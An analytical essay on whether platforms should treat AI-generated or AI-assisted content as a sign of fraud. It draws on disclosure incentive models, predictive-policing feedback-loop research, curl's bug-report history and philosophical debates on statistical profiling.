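Some creators already avoid disclosing their use of AI because they worry about how audiences will react. LeeYouk interviewed two creators. The first had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout and had not disclosed it, partly for fear that people would see an AI label, assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. The other recalled a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation.

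Academic researchers gave similar accounts in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026). They often described disclosure as an "honour" system, because nobody could check it. One said they would "keep it high level", and another would mention AI only if its contribution was substantial. Suspicion could therefore make labels rarer and the remaining ones vaguer, so that a classifier would be less able to tell a song written by AI from one mastered by AI.

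Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a model of how creators make this choice. Suppose a piece of AI content would be worth *v* to viewers who did not know its origin, and that they value it at only a fraction *f* of this if it has a label. A creator who conceals the AI use gets the full *v* unless the platform detects it, which happens with probability *β*. After detection, viewers discount the content by a further factor *k* because the creator hid something, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. Leaving out production costs and the platform's commission, which are the same either way, the creator's payoffs are:

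- disclose: *f* × *v*
- conceal: (1 − *β*) × *v* + *β* × (*f* × *k* × *v* − *p*)

Wu and colleagues set *β* to 0.6 and *k* to 0.8 in their illustrations. If *v* is 1 and concealment carries no penalty, creators do better by disclosing only if their viewers keep at least 77% of their regard for the work after seeing the label.

The model does not include fraud checks, but we can add them. Suppose the platform imposes a penalty *s* on any content it knows to be AI-generated, perhaps through delayed payments or reduced reach. Creators who disclose always incur this penalty, while those who conceal incur it only 60% of the time. If *s* is 0.1, disclosure is worthwhile only if viewers keep at least 85% of their regard. If *s* is 0.3, no creator gains by disclosing, even if viewers do not mind AI at all.

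Real creators are less calculating than the model assumes, and some will label their work regardless. But the model shows why treating all AI content as equally suspicious would still discourage labelling. A platform can only apply that suspicion to content it has identified as AI-generated, and labelling ensures that the content is identified.

Wu and colleagues also find that a platform may not want to enforce disclosure. In their model, a disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit, and it raises the platform's profit only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheap to make. Once AI content becomes valuable enough, the platform profits most by not penalizing creators who hide it.

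### Unlabelled AI music

A leaked record-company report suggests that a lot of popular AI music has no AI label. The Guardian obtained the report from one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. According to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026), the report found unlabelled AI tracks with millions of plays on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The same release could have an AI label on one service and none on another. The examples included music by the AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue.

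The services responded differently. Spotify said it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans, but some of the unlabelled acts presented themselves as human. Apple Music said it was asking labels and distributors to review the tracks and add AI tags. YouTube added the missing labels. Deezer, which the report rated the most consistent, said that uploaders can use tools to remove the traces its detector looks for.

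Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' copyright, told The Guardian that services still rely too heavily on uploaders to disclose AI use. The findings fit that view, but they come from a company whose artists compete with AI music, and Houghton gives examples but not the share of AI tracks that lack labels. We also can't tell whether the uploaders were hiding their AI use, didn't know the rules, or had labelled a track on one service but the label didn't carry over to another. An unlabelled track with millions of plays may also just be popular with listeners.

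Spotify's treatment of AI personas shows how a service can unintentionally discourage honest labelling. Its badge shows whether the artist opted in or Spotify applied it, Michigan Public reports. But Spotify leaves personas with either kind of badge out of its recommendations by default, so an artist who opts in loses this exposure immediately, while one who doesn't keeps it until Spotify notices.

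### What listeners want from labels

Most listeners want AI music labelled. In November 2026, Wendel published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos carried out for Deezer. Of these people, 80% said services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among people who use streaming services, 72% wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music, and 41% wanted to be able to filter it out.

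Deezer has a commercial interest in these results, but the demand for labels is too broad to dismiss. It also reflects more than hostility to AI. Although 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, 45% found it acceptable for that artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one. 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity.

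People need labels to act on these preferences, because they are poor at noticing AI music themselves. Three quarters of the streaming users thought they had none in their playlists, unlike most of the new Deezer subscribers mentioned earlier, who did have some. (These were different groups of people, so the comparison is only approximate.)

Listeners want AI-assisted music to be labelled, but this is especially hard to do without creators' help. Deezer's detector looks for fully AI-generated tracks, and often only the musician knows whether AI wrote a harmony or cleaned up a vocal. If musicians learn that labelling a song as AI-assisted may lead to a fraud review, listeners will get less of the information they asked for. Listeners can also want to know how a song was made without wanting the service to suspect the singer of fraud.

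### Would mandatory marking or better detection solve the problem?

One reply is that platforms would not need to rely on creators to label their content honestly if AI generators marked all their output automatically or if detectors became reliable.

Automatic marking would help with people who forget to label their work or do not know they should, but fraudsters can still remove the marks. Suppose that in the original example, 95% of honest AI users leave the marks in place and 95% of fraudsters remove them. The marked group would contain 950 honest creators and 15 fraudsters, a fraud rate of 1.6%. That is even lower than the rate for voluntarily labelled content, so the platform would have even less reason to suspect marked content. If it did so anyway, honest creators would also have a reason to remove the marks.

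Provenance marks also disappear when no one is trying to hide the AI use. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded AI content with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received labels, and the platforms commonly removed the signals after upload. A creator who left the signals in place could therefore look like someone who had concealed the AI use.

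A perfect detector would be a better solution. Nobody could gain by hiding AI use, so honest creators would lose nothing by labelling their work. If the platform also penalised concealment, fraudsters would have a reason to label theirs too. The label would then add nothing to what the detector shows, and the fraud rate for all AI users in the example would be 23%, whether the platform learned of their AI use from a label or from the detector. The platform would still have to decide how much weight to give that figure after looking at their other behaviour.

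Real detectors make mistakes, which considerably lowers the share of fraudsters among the unlabelled creators they flag. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95% of AI content and 95% of human-made content. If 80% of honest AI users and 5% of fraudsters label their work, the detector will flag about 911 creators who didn't use a label. About 271 are fraudsters, 190 are honest AI users, and 450, about half, did not use AI and had nothing to disclose. Only 30% of those flagged are fraudsters, compared with 59% for a perfect detector.

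Declaring they used no AI may not help these 450 people much. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes the classic economic argument that sellers of good products will reveal their quality if they can prove it at no cost, which leaves only the worst sellers silent. But musicians usually can't prove they didn't use AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) predicts that people who believe AI use is common will be suspicious of such denials.

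A platform could still deter concealment by auditing some creators and penalising those who broke the disclosure rules. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how audits can make an easily faked signal useful again. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2. The penalty for being caught is 2. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.3 on average, which is still less than earning the credential. If the lender catches 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

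Only the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty matters to the applicant, so a lender could get the same deterrence from rare checks with harsh penalties or frequent checks with mild ones. But the choice matters a great deal to honest people whom the lender wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties and little detection, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare prefers the opposite. A platform that bans creators for undisclosed AI use, based on a detector that is sometimes wrong, would be making the same choice as the firm.

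In the extended version of Wu and colleagues' model, a suspicion penalty of 0.3 on AI content removes any incentive to disclose. Adding a penalty of 0.2 for detected concealment would exactly restore the original incentive. The platform could also restore it without a second penalty by not counting AI origin as a sign of fraud.

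## Can suspicion produce the evidence that seems to confirm it?

In the labelling example, the fraud rate among labelled creators rose from 1.8% to 7% because honest people stopped labelling. If a misuse classifier were retrained on data from those creators, there would be good statistical evidence for treating labels as suspicious. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

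Suspicion of AI-generated content can seem to confirm itself in other ways too. Reviewers may record more fraud among AI uploaders only because they check them more. Penalties may drive honest AI users away, and limits on reach may deprive them of listeners, so that a larger share of what remains is fraudulent. A platform may also keep acting on a correlation that has disappeared. These problems need different remedies, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

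### Reviewers find fraud where they look

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in policing. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined PredPol, a program that uses the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast where police should patrol. They wanted to compare recorded drug crime in Oakland, California, with actual drug crime. Nobody has a complete record of actual drug crime, so they estimated it by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics.

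Lum and Isaac estimated that rates of drug use varied little across Oakland, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When the researchers ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The algorithm doesn't use race, but it uses location, which was closely related to race. A fraud model that isn't given AI provenance as an input could similarly infer it from upload volume or choice of distributor.

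Lum and Isaac then simulated the feedback loop. They assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm's forecasts became more and more concentrated on the places it had already flagged, although drug use in the simulation had not changed.

The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions from a real deployment. The study therefore shows what the algorithm can do with such data, but not what happened in Oakland. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds to doubts about the study's estimates of drug use by arguing that even if the police started with representative data, it would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts and found more crime where they were sent.

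### A review queue as an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this loop with a mathematical model of coloured balls in an urn. The model is about where to send a police officer each day, but it applies just as well to a platform deciding whose account to review next.

A platform could choose which accounts to review by drawing balls from an urn. The urn holds one red ball for every fraud recorded among AI uploaders and one black ball for every fraud recorded among other uploaders. For each review, the platform draws a ball at random, checks an account from the matching group, and puts the ball back. If the account was fraudulent, it adds another ball of the same colour. The more fraud it has recorded in a group, the more often it checks that group.

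Even if both groups have the same fraud rate, the reviews don't even out. The share that goes to AI uploaders settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. Suppose the urn starts with 20 red balls and 10 black ones, perhaps because reviewers spent their first month on a tip about an AI bot farm. AI uploaders then have about a 97% chance of getting more than half of the reviews in the long run. On average they will get two thirds, despite being no more likely to commit fraud.

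The platform's records would seem to justify this, because about two thirds of the recorded frauds would involve AI uploaders. But if the platform divided each group's frauds by its number of reviews, it would find the same hit rate in both groups. The urn is misleading because it leaves out the number of reviews.

If the fraud rates differ, the imbalance keeps growing. Suppose 11% of AI uploaders and 10% of others are fraudulent, and half the balls are red. The next ball the platform adds will be red with probability 0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.10), or 52.4%. The extra red balls make reviews of AI uploaders slightly more common, which makes further red balls more likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that even a tiny difference in fraud rates eventually pushes the riskier group's share of reviews toward 100%.

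This drift can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, a rough calculation suggests that the platform would need about 2.9 million reviews before two thirds of them went to AI uploaders. If the fraud rates were 20% and 10%, about 2,500 would be enough. So when the rates are nearly equal, an accidental imbalance at the start is probably a bigger problem than the drift. A classifier that discards old records should drift faster, because each new fraud makes up more of its data.

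Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on the Oakland data, letting old records gradually expire. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. One had an estimated 56.7% of the pair's drug crime, and the model ended up sending all the patrols there.

Their correction is to discount the frauds found in a group according to how often the platform checks it. Suppose 90% of 1,000 reviews go to AI uploaders, and 10% of the accounts in each group are fraudulent. Reviewers will find about 90 frauds among AI uploaders and 10 among the others. Before updating the urn, the platform randomly drops 90% of the first group's cases and 10% of the second's, which leaves about nine from each. It still acts on all 100 frauds, and drops cases only from the data that guide future reviews. It could instead keep every case and divide each group's total by its share of the reviews, which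 gives 100 for both. With this correction, the simulated patrols settled close to the true 56.7%.

The correction needs some reviews in every group, because weighting can't account for fraud in a group that nobody reviewed. It also assumes that reviewers recognise fraud equally well in both groups. If an "AI-generated" flag makes them more likely to call an account fraudulent, the weights won't correct that bias.

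### When victims report the fraud

Recorded fraud depends less on where reviewers look if victims also report it. Ensign and colleagues find that such reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. Suppose 20% of AI uploaders and 10% of others are fraudulent. Reviews in proportion to those rates would send two thirds of checks to AI uploaders. In the urn model, that share would approach 100% with reviewers' finds alone, but would settle at about 73% if accurate reports from victims were given equal weight.

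A field trial in Los Angeles offers some evidence that the loop isn't inevitable. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received maps marking 20 small areas to patrol. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the areas, and the officers didn't know which.

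The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the marked areas and days when it didn't. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but the areas it chose also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

This is better evidence of what happens when police use such a system than a simulation is, but it doesn't contradict the Oakland study. The Los Angeles algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, while the Oakland study used drug crimes, which police mostly discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results might be worse with data on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion. Both kinds of day also took place in the same divisions, so the trial could not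 detect a distortion that built up slowly in the records and affected both. The researchers were also not independent, since PredPol's founders carried out the study, according to The Markup's article, which the AI Incident Database reprints.

Some platform fraud is more like burglary, in that victims tend to report it. A cardholder who notices a strange charge will probably dispute it, whether or not the fraud team was suspicious of the shop's AI-written listing. Labels from payment records should therefore at least weaken a feedback loop, though no comparable trial seems to have tested whether they prevent one. Streaming fraud is more like drug crime, because the musicians who lose money from the shared royalty pool can't see who took it.

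A streaming service can still protect itself from fraud by running the same bot detection on every stream. If Deezer does this, extra attention to AI music cannot have inflated its figure that up to 85% of streams of AI music are fraudulent, but the company hasn't said whether its analysts examine AI tracks more closely.

Reports from victims are also incomplete. If a marketplace blocks a seller because the listing is AI-generated, nobody can buy from that seller, so the marketplace never finds out whether the seller was honest. Ensign and colleagues note that hiring algorithms have the same problem, since employers only learn how well someone works if they hire them.

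### Penalties can make a belief true

Penalties can change the fraud rate itself, whereas suspicion in the urn model only distorts the records. Suppose a service has 900 honest AI uploaders and 100 fraudulent ones, and delays all their payments by three months. If half the honest uploaders leave for another service and the fraudsters stay, the fraud rate rises from 10% to 18%. Reviewing everyone equally would still find the higher rate, because the increase is real. The rate could instead fall if the fraudsters need quick payment and leave first.

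Suspicion can also change how people behave. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models this in employment. Employers can see which of two groups a worker belongs to and how well the worker did on an imperfect test, but not whether the worker has the skills for a better job. Acquiring those skills takes effort. If employers believe that few people in a group have them, they demand better test results from that group. Acquiring the skills is then less likely to lead to a better job, so fewer people in the group acquire them, and the employers' belief proves correct. This can happen even if the two groups were initially identical.

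In an invented version for a streaming service, musicians hire promoters, some of whom secretly use bots. Finding an honest promoter takes effort worth between $0 and $80, with musicians spread evenly across that range. The service pays $100 to each musician it trusts. Before deciding, it runs a check that comes out clean, unclear or suspicious. Careful musicians get a clean result 20% of the time and an unclear one 80% of the time. Careless musicians get an unclear result 40% of the time and a suspicious one 60% of the time. The service always pays after a clean result and never after a suspicious one, so it only has to decide whether to pay after an unclear one.

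| | Service pays after unclear results | Service doesn't pay after unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful musician is paid | 100% | 20% |
| Chance that a careless musician is paid | 40% | 0% |
| Average gain from being careful | $60 | $20 |
| Musicians who are careful | 75% | 25% |
| Careful musicians among unclear results | 86% | 40% |

Suppose the service wants to pay after unclear results only when most of those results come from careful musicians. Then either policy, paying or not paying, produces the evidence that justifies it. The service could trust musicians who don't use AI, distrust those who do, and have accurate data to support both decisions, even if the two groups started out the same. Auditing past cases wouldn't reveal the problem. To discover it, the service would have to trust musicians who use AI for long enough to give them a reason to be careful.

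There is limited evidence that suspicion produces its own confirmation in practice. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) compared the performance of the same cashiers in a French supermarket chain under different managers, using schedules that were close to random. When minority cashiers worked with managers who were biased according to a psychological test, they were absent more often and scanned items more slowly. On days with unbiased managers, they did better than other cashiers. Averaged over all days, minority and other cashiers performed about equally, so the averages hid the effect of manager bias.

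This is good evidence that people can do worse because of how others treat them. But minority cashiers apparently did worse because biased managers interacted with them less, whereas in Coate and Loury's model the cause is a higher standard. In a review of research on racial discrimination in employment, Lang and Lehmann write that models of this kind, at their current stage of development, "have little empirical content". There seems to be no direct test on people who use AI.

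Forcing a service to approve both groups at the same rate might not solve the problem either. Coate and Loury show that employers under such a rule may lower the standard for the distrusted group so far that its members can succeed without acquiring the skills, so the employers' low opinion of them remains accurate. But in laboratory experiments, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) easily reproduced the outcome where the rule works and failed to reproduce the one where it backfires. Participants invested more than the theory predicted.

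### Retraining on data the model has changed

Could a platform solve these problems by regularly retraining its classifier? *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from the same distribution whichever model is in use. In this framework, the distribution depends on the model, and *D*(*θ*) is the distribution that results from using a model with parameters *θ*.

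Suppose that 6% of AI uploaders would be fraudsters if the platform did not suspect them at all. Each percentage point that the platform adds to its predicted fraud rate drives away enough honest uploaders to raise the actual rate by 0.4 points:

actual fraud rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted fraud rate

If the platform starts by predicting 30%, the actual rate is 18%. It retrains and predicts 18%, which lowers the actual rate to 13.2%. The next prediction lowers it to 11.3%, and the rate eventually settles at 10%. Starting with a prediction of 6% also leads to 10%. Retraining therefore lowers an exaggerated initial prediction, but never to the 6% that would hold without suspicion. At 10%, the prediction matches the actual rate, so testing it against new data won't show that suspicion causes four of the ten percentage points.

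Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. For example, if each one-point increase in the predicted fraud rate raised the actual rate by more than one point, the predictions could climb until no honest uploaders remained.

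Choosing the model with the smallest error can make things worse. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias moves towards the model's prediction. In one example, the coin would land heads 60% of the time without this influence, and retraining settles on a prediction of 62.5%. But predicting 66.7% gives the smallest average error, because exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A platform that chose its fraud model purely for accuracy might favour one that drove honest users away, since a group made up entirely of fraudsters is very easy to predict.

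The more recent *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is more encouraging. It proves that suitable retraining converges towards the direction of a "stable signal", if one exists, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. Roughly, a stable signal is a pattern in the data that doesn't come from the model's influence. This gives some hope that a classifier will learn which evidence really is associated with fraud. But the result only covers direction, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will learn how suspicious to be.

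### How reduced reach raises the fraud rate

A platform can also raise a fraud rate without changing how anyone behaves or making mistakes in its records. Suppose AI tracks get 400 bot streams and 100 genuine ones, so 80% of their streams are fraudulent. The platform then stops recommending them, and their genuine streams fall to 50. There are still 400 bot streams, because the bots' operators choose what they play. The fraud rate is now 89% (400 of 450). Halving the genuine streams has doubled the odds that a stream is fraudulent, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1.

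Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks either, which has probably raised their fraud rate somewhat. In the worst month of 2025, 85% of AI streams were fraudulent and 15% were genuine. If recommendations had doubled the genuine streams, the fraud rate would have been 74%. If they had added only a tenth, it would have been 84%. To match the 8% rate across Deezer's whole catalogue, AI tracks would have needed about 65 times as many genuine streams. Recommendations seem unlikely to make that much difference, so reduced reach probably explains only part of the gap.

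Deezer's published data are not enough to determine how large that part is, because they do not include the fraud rate for AI tracks before Deezer stopped recommending them, or the share of genuine listening to other music that comes from recommendations.

The effect probably doesn't explain why the reported maximum fraud rate rose from 70% to 85%. When Deezer gave the 70% figure, AI tracks had about 0.5% of all streams, so genuine AI streams made up about 0.15%. With a fraud rate of 85% and an AI share of 1–3%, they make up between 0.15% and 0.45%. If these figures are representative, genuine listening to AI music grew at least as fast as listening on the rest of the service, and fraud grew faster still.

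Deezer could measure the effect by leaving a random sample of AI tracks in its recommendations and comparing their fraud rate with that of the other AI tracks. It could also publish the average number of fraudulent streams per AI track, which doesn't depend on how many genuine listeners the tracks have.

### When the evidence is out of date

Even accurate evidence can mislead a platform that relies on it for too long. One example is curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws. AI chatbots then made it easy to write reports that sounded expert but described flaws that didn't exist.

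In the blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that about 20% of submissions in 2025 were "AI slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours. Stenberg thought that many of the reporters believed they were helping, so most of the slop was probably not fraud.

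In May 2025, Stenberg announced that anyone reporting a security bug to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that those who had could expect extra questions. In the same post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, he wrote that curl had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". On that evidence, AI use was a very strong sign that a report was invalid.

The evidence may have been somewhat skewed even then. Stenberg mentions other bad reports that the team suspected were AI-written but couldn't immediately identify as such. Good reports written with AI would presumably have been at least as hard to spot, so the team may have credited some of them to people working alone.

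In early 2026, according to LWN, a site that covers free software, Stenberg said that only one report in 20 or 30 was valid, down from about one in six. He suspected that the rewards were attracting bad reports, and curl stopped paying them at the end of January.

The reports improved sharply from March. By April, curl was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before the slop, even though people had used AI for almost all of them. By the autumn, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so AI use had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

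If curl had rejected every report that involved AI in 2025, it would have missed few genuine vulnerabilities. The project received about two reports a week and 5% of them were valid, which is one genuine vulnerability every ten weeks, counting reports made with and without AI. In 2026 it received more than one report a day and about 15% of them were valid, so the same policy would have rejected roughly one genuine vulnerability a week. Curl also could not have discovered that AI reports had improved, because nobody would have checked them.

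We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better AI and how much from removing the rewards, which may have put off people looking for easy money. AI tools had become useful, leading to at least 200 bug fixes in curl by May 2026. But they still reported ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. When Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found only one report completely wrong.

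Outdated figures can also persist in research. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in August, presents curl as a leading example of the harm from AI reports. It gives the 2025 figures and the end of the rewards in January, but not the improvement that followed. A prior based on it would have been months out of date.

According to the same survey, AI detectors and watermarks show where a report came from, not whether it is correct. Curl's team can often test a reported flaw by running the code. A streaming service has no such test for a new song, so it may take much longer to notice if the people uploading AI music have become more honest.

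## Is it fair to treat people as suspects because of the tool they used?

Suppose a platform has avoided all of these mistakes. Its figures are up to date, it audits random samples, and it has good evidence that people who use AI commit fraud more often than its other uploaders. It therefore delays the royalties of a musician who wrote a string part with AI and has never used a bot. Even if she accepts the statistics, she can object that the platform is penalizing her for what other people did.

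The platform could defend itself with this argument:

1. People who use AI on this platform commit fraud more often than people who don't, even when the other evidence about them is the same.
2. The platform should therefore assign a higher probability of fraud to someone who uses AI.
3. It is fair to burden people according to how probable it is that they are committing fraud.
4. AI use is not an exception, as race would be, because people choose it and can give it up.
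5. So it is fair for the platform to burden people who use AI more than others.

The first premise is a factual claim, and no published data establish it. Deezer's fraud figures count streams, not people, and the company has not compared AI tracks with other tracks that have similar listening patterns. A platform can use this argument only if it can show that the premise is true of its own uploaders. If it can, the musician has to reject one of the other premises to avoid the conclusion.

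### Can moral costs change what it is reasonable to believe?

Some philosophers think we need more evidence to believe something about a person when a mistake would wrong them. This view, known as moral encroachment, challenges the second premise, which looks like a simple application of Bayes' rule. One of their standard examples is the historian John Hope Franklin, whom a woman at his club mistook for an attendant. They think she wronged him by assuming he was one, even if most of the Black men in the building were attendants.

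Sarah Moss wrote in 2018 that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical pattern. If we can't rule that out, she argued, we lack the knowledge we need to judge them. A platform could reply that it has kept the exceptions in mind, since an 85% chance of fraud leaves a 15% chance of innocence.

Rima Basu argued in 2019 that a belief can wrong someone even if it fits the evidence, such as the belief, based on a diner's race, that he will tip badly. The usual objection is that we should believe what the evidence supports and apply morality only to what we do about it. A fraud analyst who refused to believe an accurate fraud rate would be worse at protecting honest musicians. A number in a database also seems unlikely to wrong anyone if nobody sees it or acts on it.

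Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (now Renée Jorgensen) offers the version that fits a classifier best. In 2020 she distinguished between assigning a high probability to something and accepting it, which means taking it for granted when deciding what to do. The woman at the club could have thought that Franklin was probably an attendant and still asked him before handing over her coat check. It hardly matters for a platform if, as critics can object, this is a view about action rather than belief. A classifier's score works like a probability, and the platform accepts that an account is fraudulent when the score passes the threshold for a penalty. The moral seriousness of a mistake is a reason to raise that threshold, but not to change the score, so the second premise still holds.

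Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that before we harm someone, our confidence should also be resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to reduce it much. In an earlier invented example, learning that an AI stream had an ordinary listening pattern cut its chance of being fraudulent from 85% to 1%. When one more fact could change an estimate that much, the service has good reason to look for that fact before withholding anyone's pay.

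### Schauer's defence of generalisations

Most of the moral dispute is about the third premise, that it is fair to burden people according to their probability of fraud. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives a well-known defence of this kind of reasoning, with dogs as his main example. Many American towns banned pit bulls in the 1980s after a series of attacks, and some owners complained of "canine racism". The Harvard Gazette (2003) reports that Schauer thinks it reasonable for safety laws to single out breeds that are more likely to attack. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) cites Humane Society figures showing that pit bulls made up 1% of American dogs but caused 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987.

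Pit bulls were therefore about 71 times as common among dogs that killed someone as among dogs in general. That is close to the likelihood ratio of 65 for AI streams in Deezer's worst month. But 85% of AI streams were fraudulent that month, while almost no pit bull kills anyone. If the country had 50 million dogs, about one pit bull in 125,000 killed someone each year. Supporters of the bans think that risk is enough to justify them, because the harm is a death and an owner can get a different dog. So it can be sensible to base a rule on a generalisation even if nearly every member of the group is harmless, and a tiny chance of a terrible harm may justify a stricter rule than a high chance of a minor one.

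Schauer doubts that it is wrong in general to rely on accurate generalisations that have exceptions. In a passage quoted by Beeghly (2018), he writes that the belief that it is wrong "may not even be plausible". But according to the publisher's summary of his *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, justice may sometimes require us to set aside even statistically sound generalisations. The third premise therefore needs conditions. We can't work them out from Schauer's example of dogs, because a dog has no claim to fair treatment as an individual and its owner loses only a choice of breed.

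### Does the harm come from profiling or from what lies behind it?

Risse and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Racial Profiling*, look for such conditions in a much harder case, police profiling by race. They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that profiling reduces crime more than other measures would for the same cost and disruption. They accept that profiling may be pointless if other factors carry much of race's predictive value, and that pointless profiling can't be morally justified. The same is true of using AI provenance if listening patterns already provide the same information.

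They argue that most of the harm of racial profiling comes from racism in the surrounding society. They call a harm expressive if it occurs mainly because of the harm attached to other practices, as when neo-Nazis march past the homes of Holocaust survivors. They think profiling would cause no resentment in a society without racism, and that banning it in a racist society would barely reduce resentment. If so, anyone weighing the harms of profiling against its benefits should count only the harm that profiling adds, which they think is often modest.

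Lever (2007) replies that profiling adds to injustice as well as reflecting it. It encourages the public to see Black people as criminals rather than victims of crime, and it probably discourages Black people from living or working in white neighbourhoods. She also thinks existing racism makes any further burden harder to justify. She borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, in which a hospital short of sterile gloves should give special consideration to patients with weak immune systems. In the same way, police should be more reluctant to burden people society already treats unjustly.

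Lever seems right that it matters who bears the harm, as well as how much harm profiling adds. Risse and Zeckhauser also concede that they can't prove the added harm is small. But the dispute matters less for AI users, because they have no history of being oppressed for using AI. The harm of a fraud check on someone who uses a music generator is mostly the direct harm: some lost time, perhaps some delayed income, and the unpleasantness of being a suspect. Lever would not dismiss that unpleasantness. Risse had suggested that white people would not mind if the police classed them as white, and she answers that they might well mind if the police classed them as a group prone to crime.

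Risse and Zeckhauser also propose a condition for imposing unequal burdens on people who object to them. If everyone needs some public good, such as security, and sharing the burden equally would be impractical, it is enough that the group with the larger burden gains more than it loses. Honest musicians who use AI gain when a platform stops fraud, because they share the royalty pool with everyone else. Suppose fraudsters take 8% of the pool, and the platform cuts that to 6% by checking AI music first. A musician who used to earn $460 a year would then earn $470. The extra $10 may be worth a few minutes answering a reviewer's questions, but not the loss of a year's royalties. AI users as a group could still gain overall if the platform wrongly banned a few of them, but those few would be worse off.

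### What does it mean to treat someone as an individual?

The musician might say that whatever the average benefit, the platform should treat her as an individual. But treating people as individuals can't mean never judging them by the groups they belong to. Beeghly gives the example of a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store. The child does nothing wrong when she asks a stranger in uniform for help because she expects employees to be helpful.

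Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means taking account of all relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. On this definition, a streaming service that penalised the musician for using AI without looking at who listens to her songs would fail to treat her as an individual. A service that ignored AI provenance would also fail if provenance was relevant. The definition therefore supports considering relevant provenance alongside other evidence.

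Beeghly objects that the definition doesn't explain why treating people as individuals matters. Someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but she doesn't wrong it. If doing the same to a person is wrong, something else must explain why, perhaps respect for persons. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, reject the definition on similar grounds, because it seems to describe only a general duty to judge carefully.

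In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) gives another account, which starts from people's autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. As Beeghly sets it out, the account has two conditions. We should give reasonable weight to evidence of how people have used their autonomy, if it is relevant and reasonably available. We should also not disparage people's ability to make choices when we judge the choices they make. Eidelson says that neither condition requires us to stop generalising.

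A musician who has released music honestly for twelve years has given a service plenty of evidence of how she uses her autonomy. If the service let a flag for AI use outweigh that record, it would fail to treat her as an individual in Eidelson's sense. A new uploader has no record, so the service could give the flag more weight. A reviewer would violate Eidelson's second condition by thinking that people who use AI can't help cheating, but not by thinking that more of them choose to cheat.

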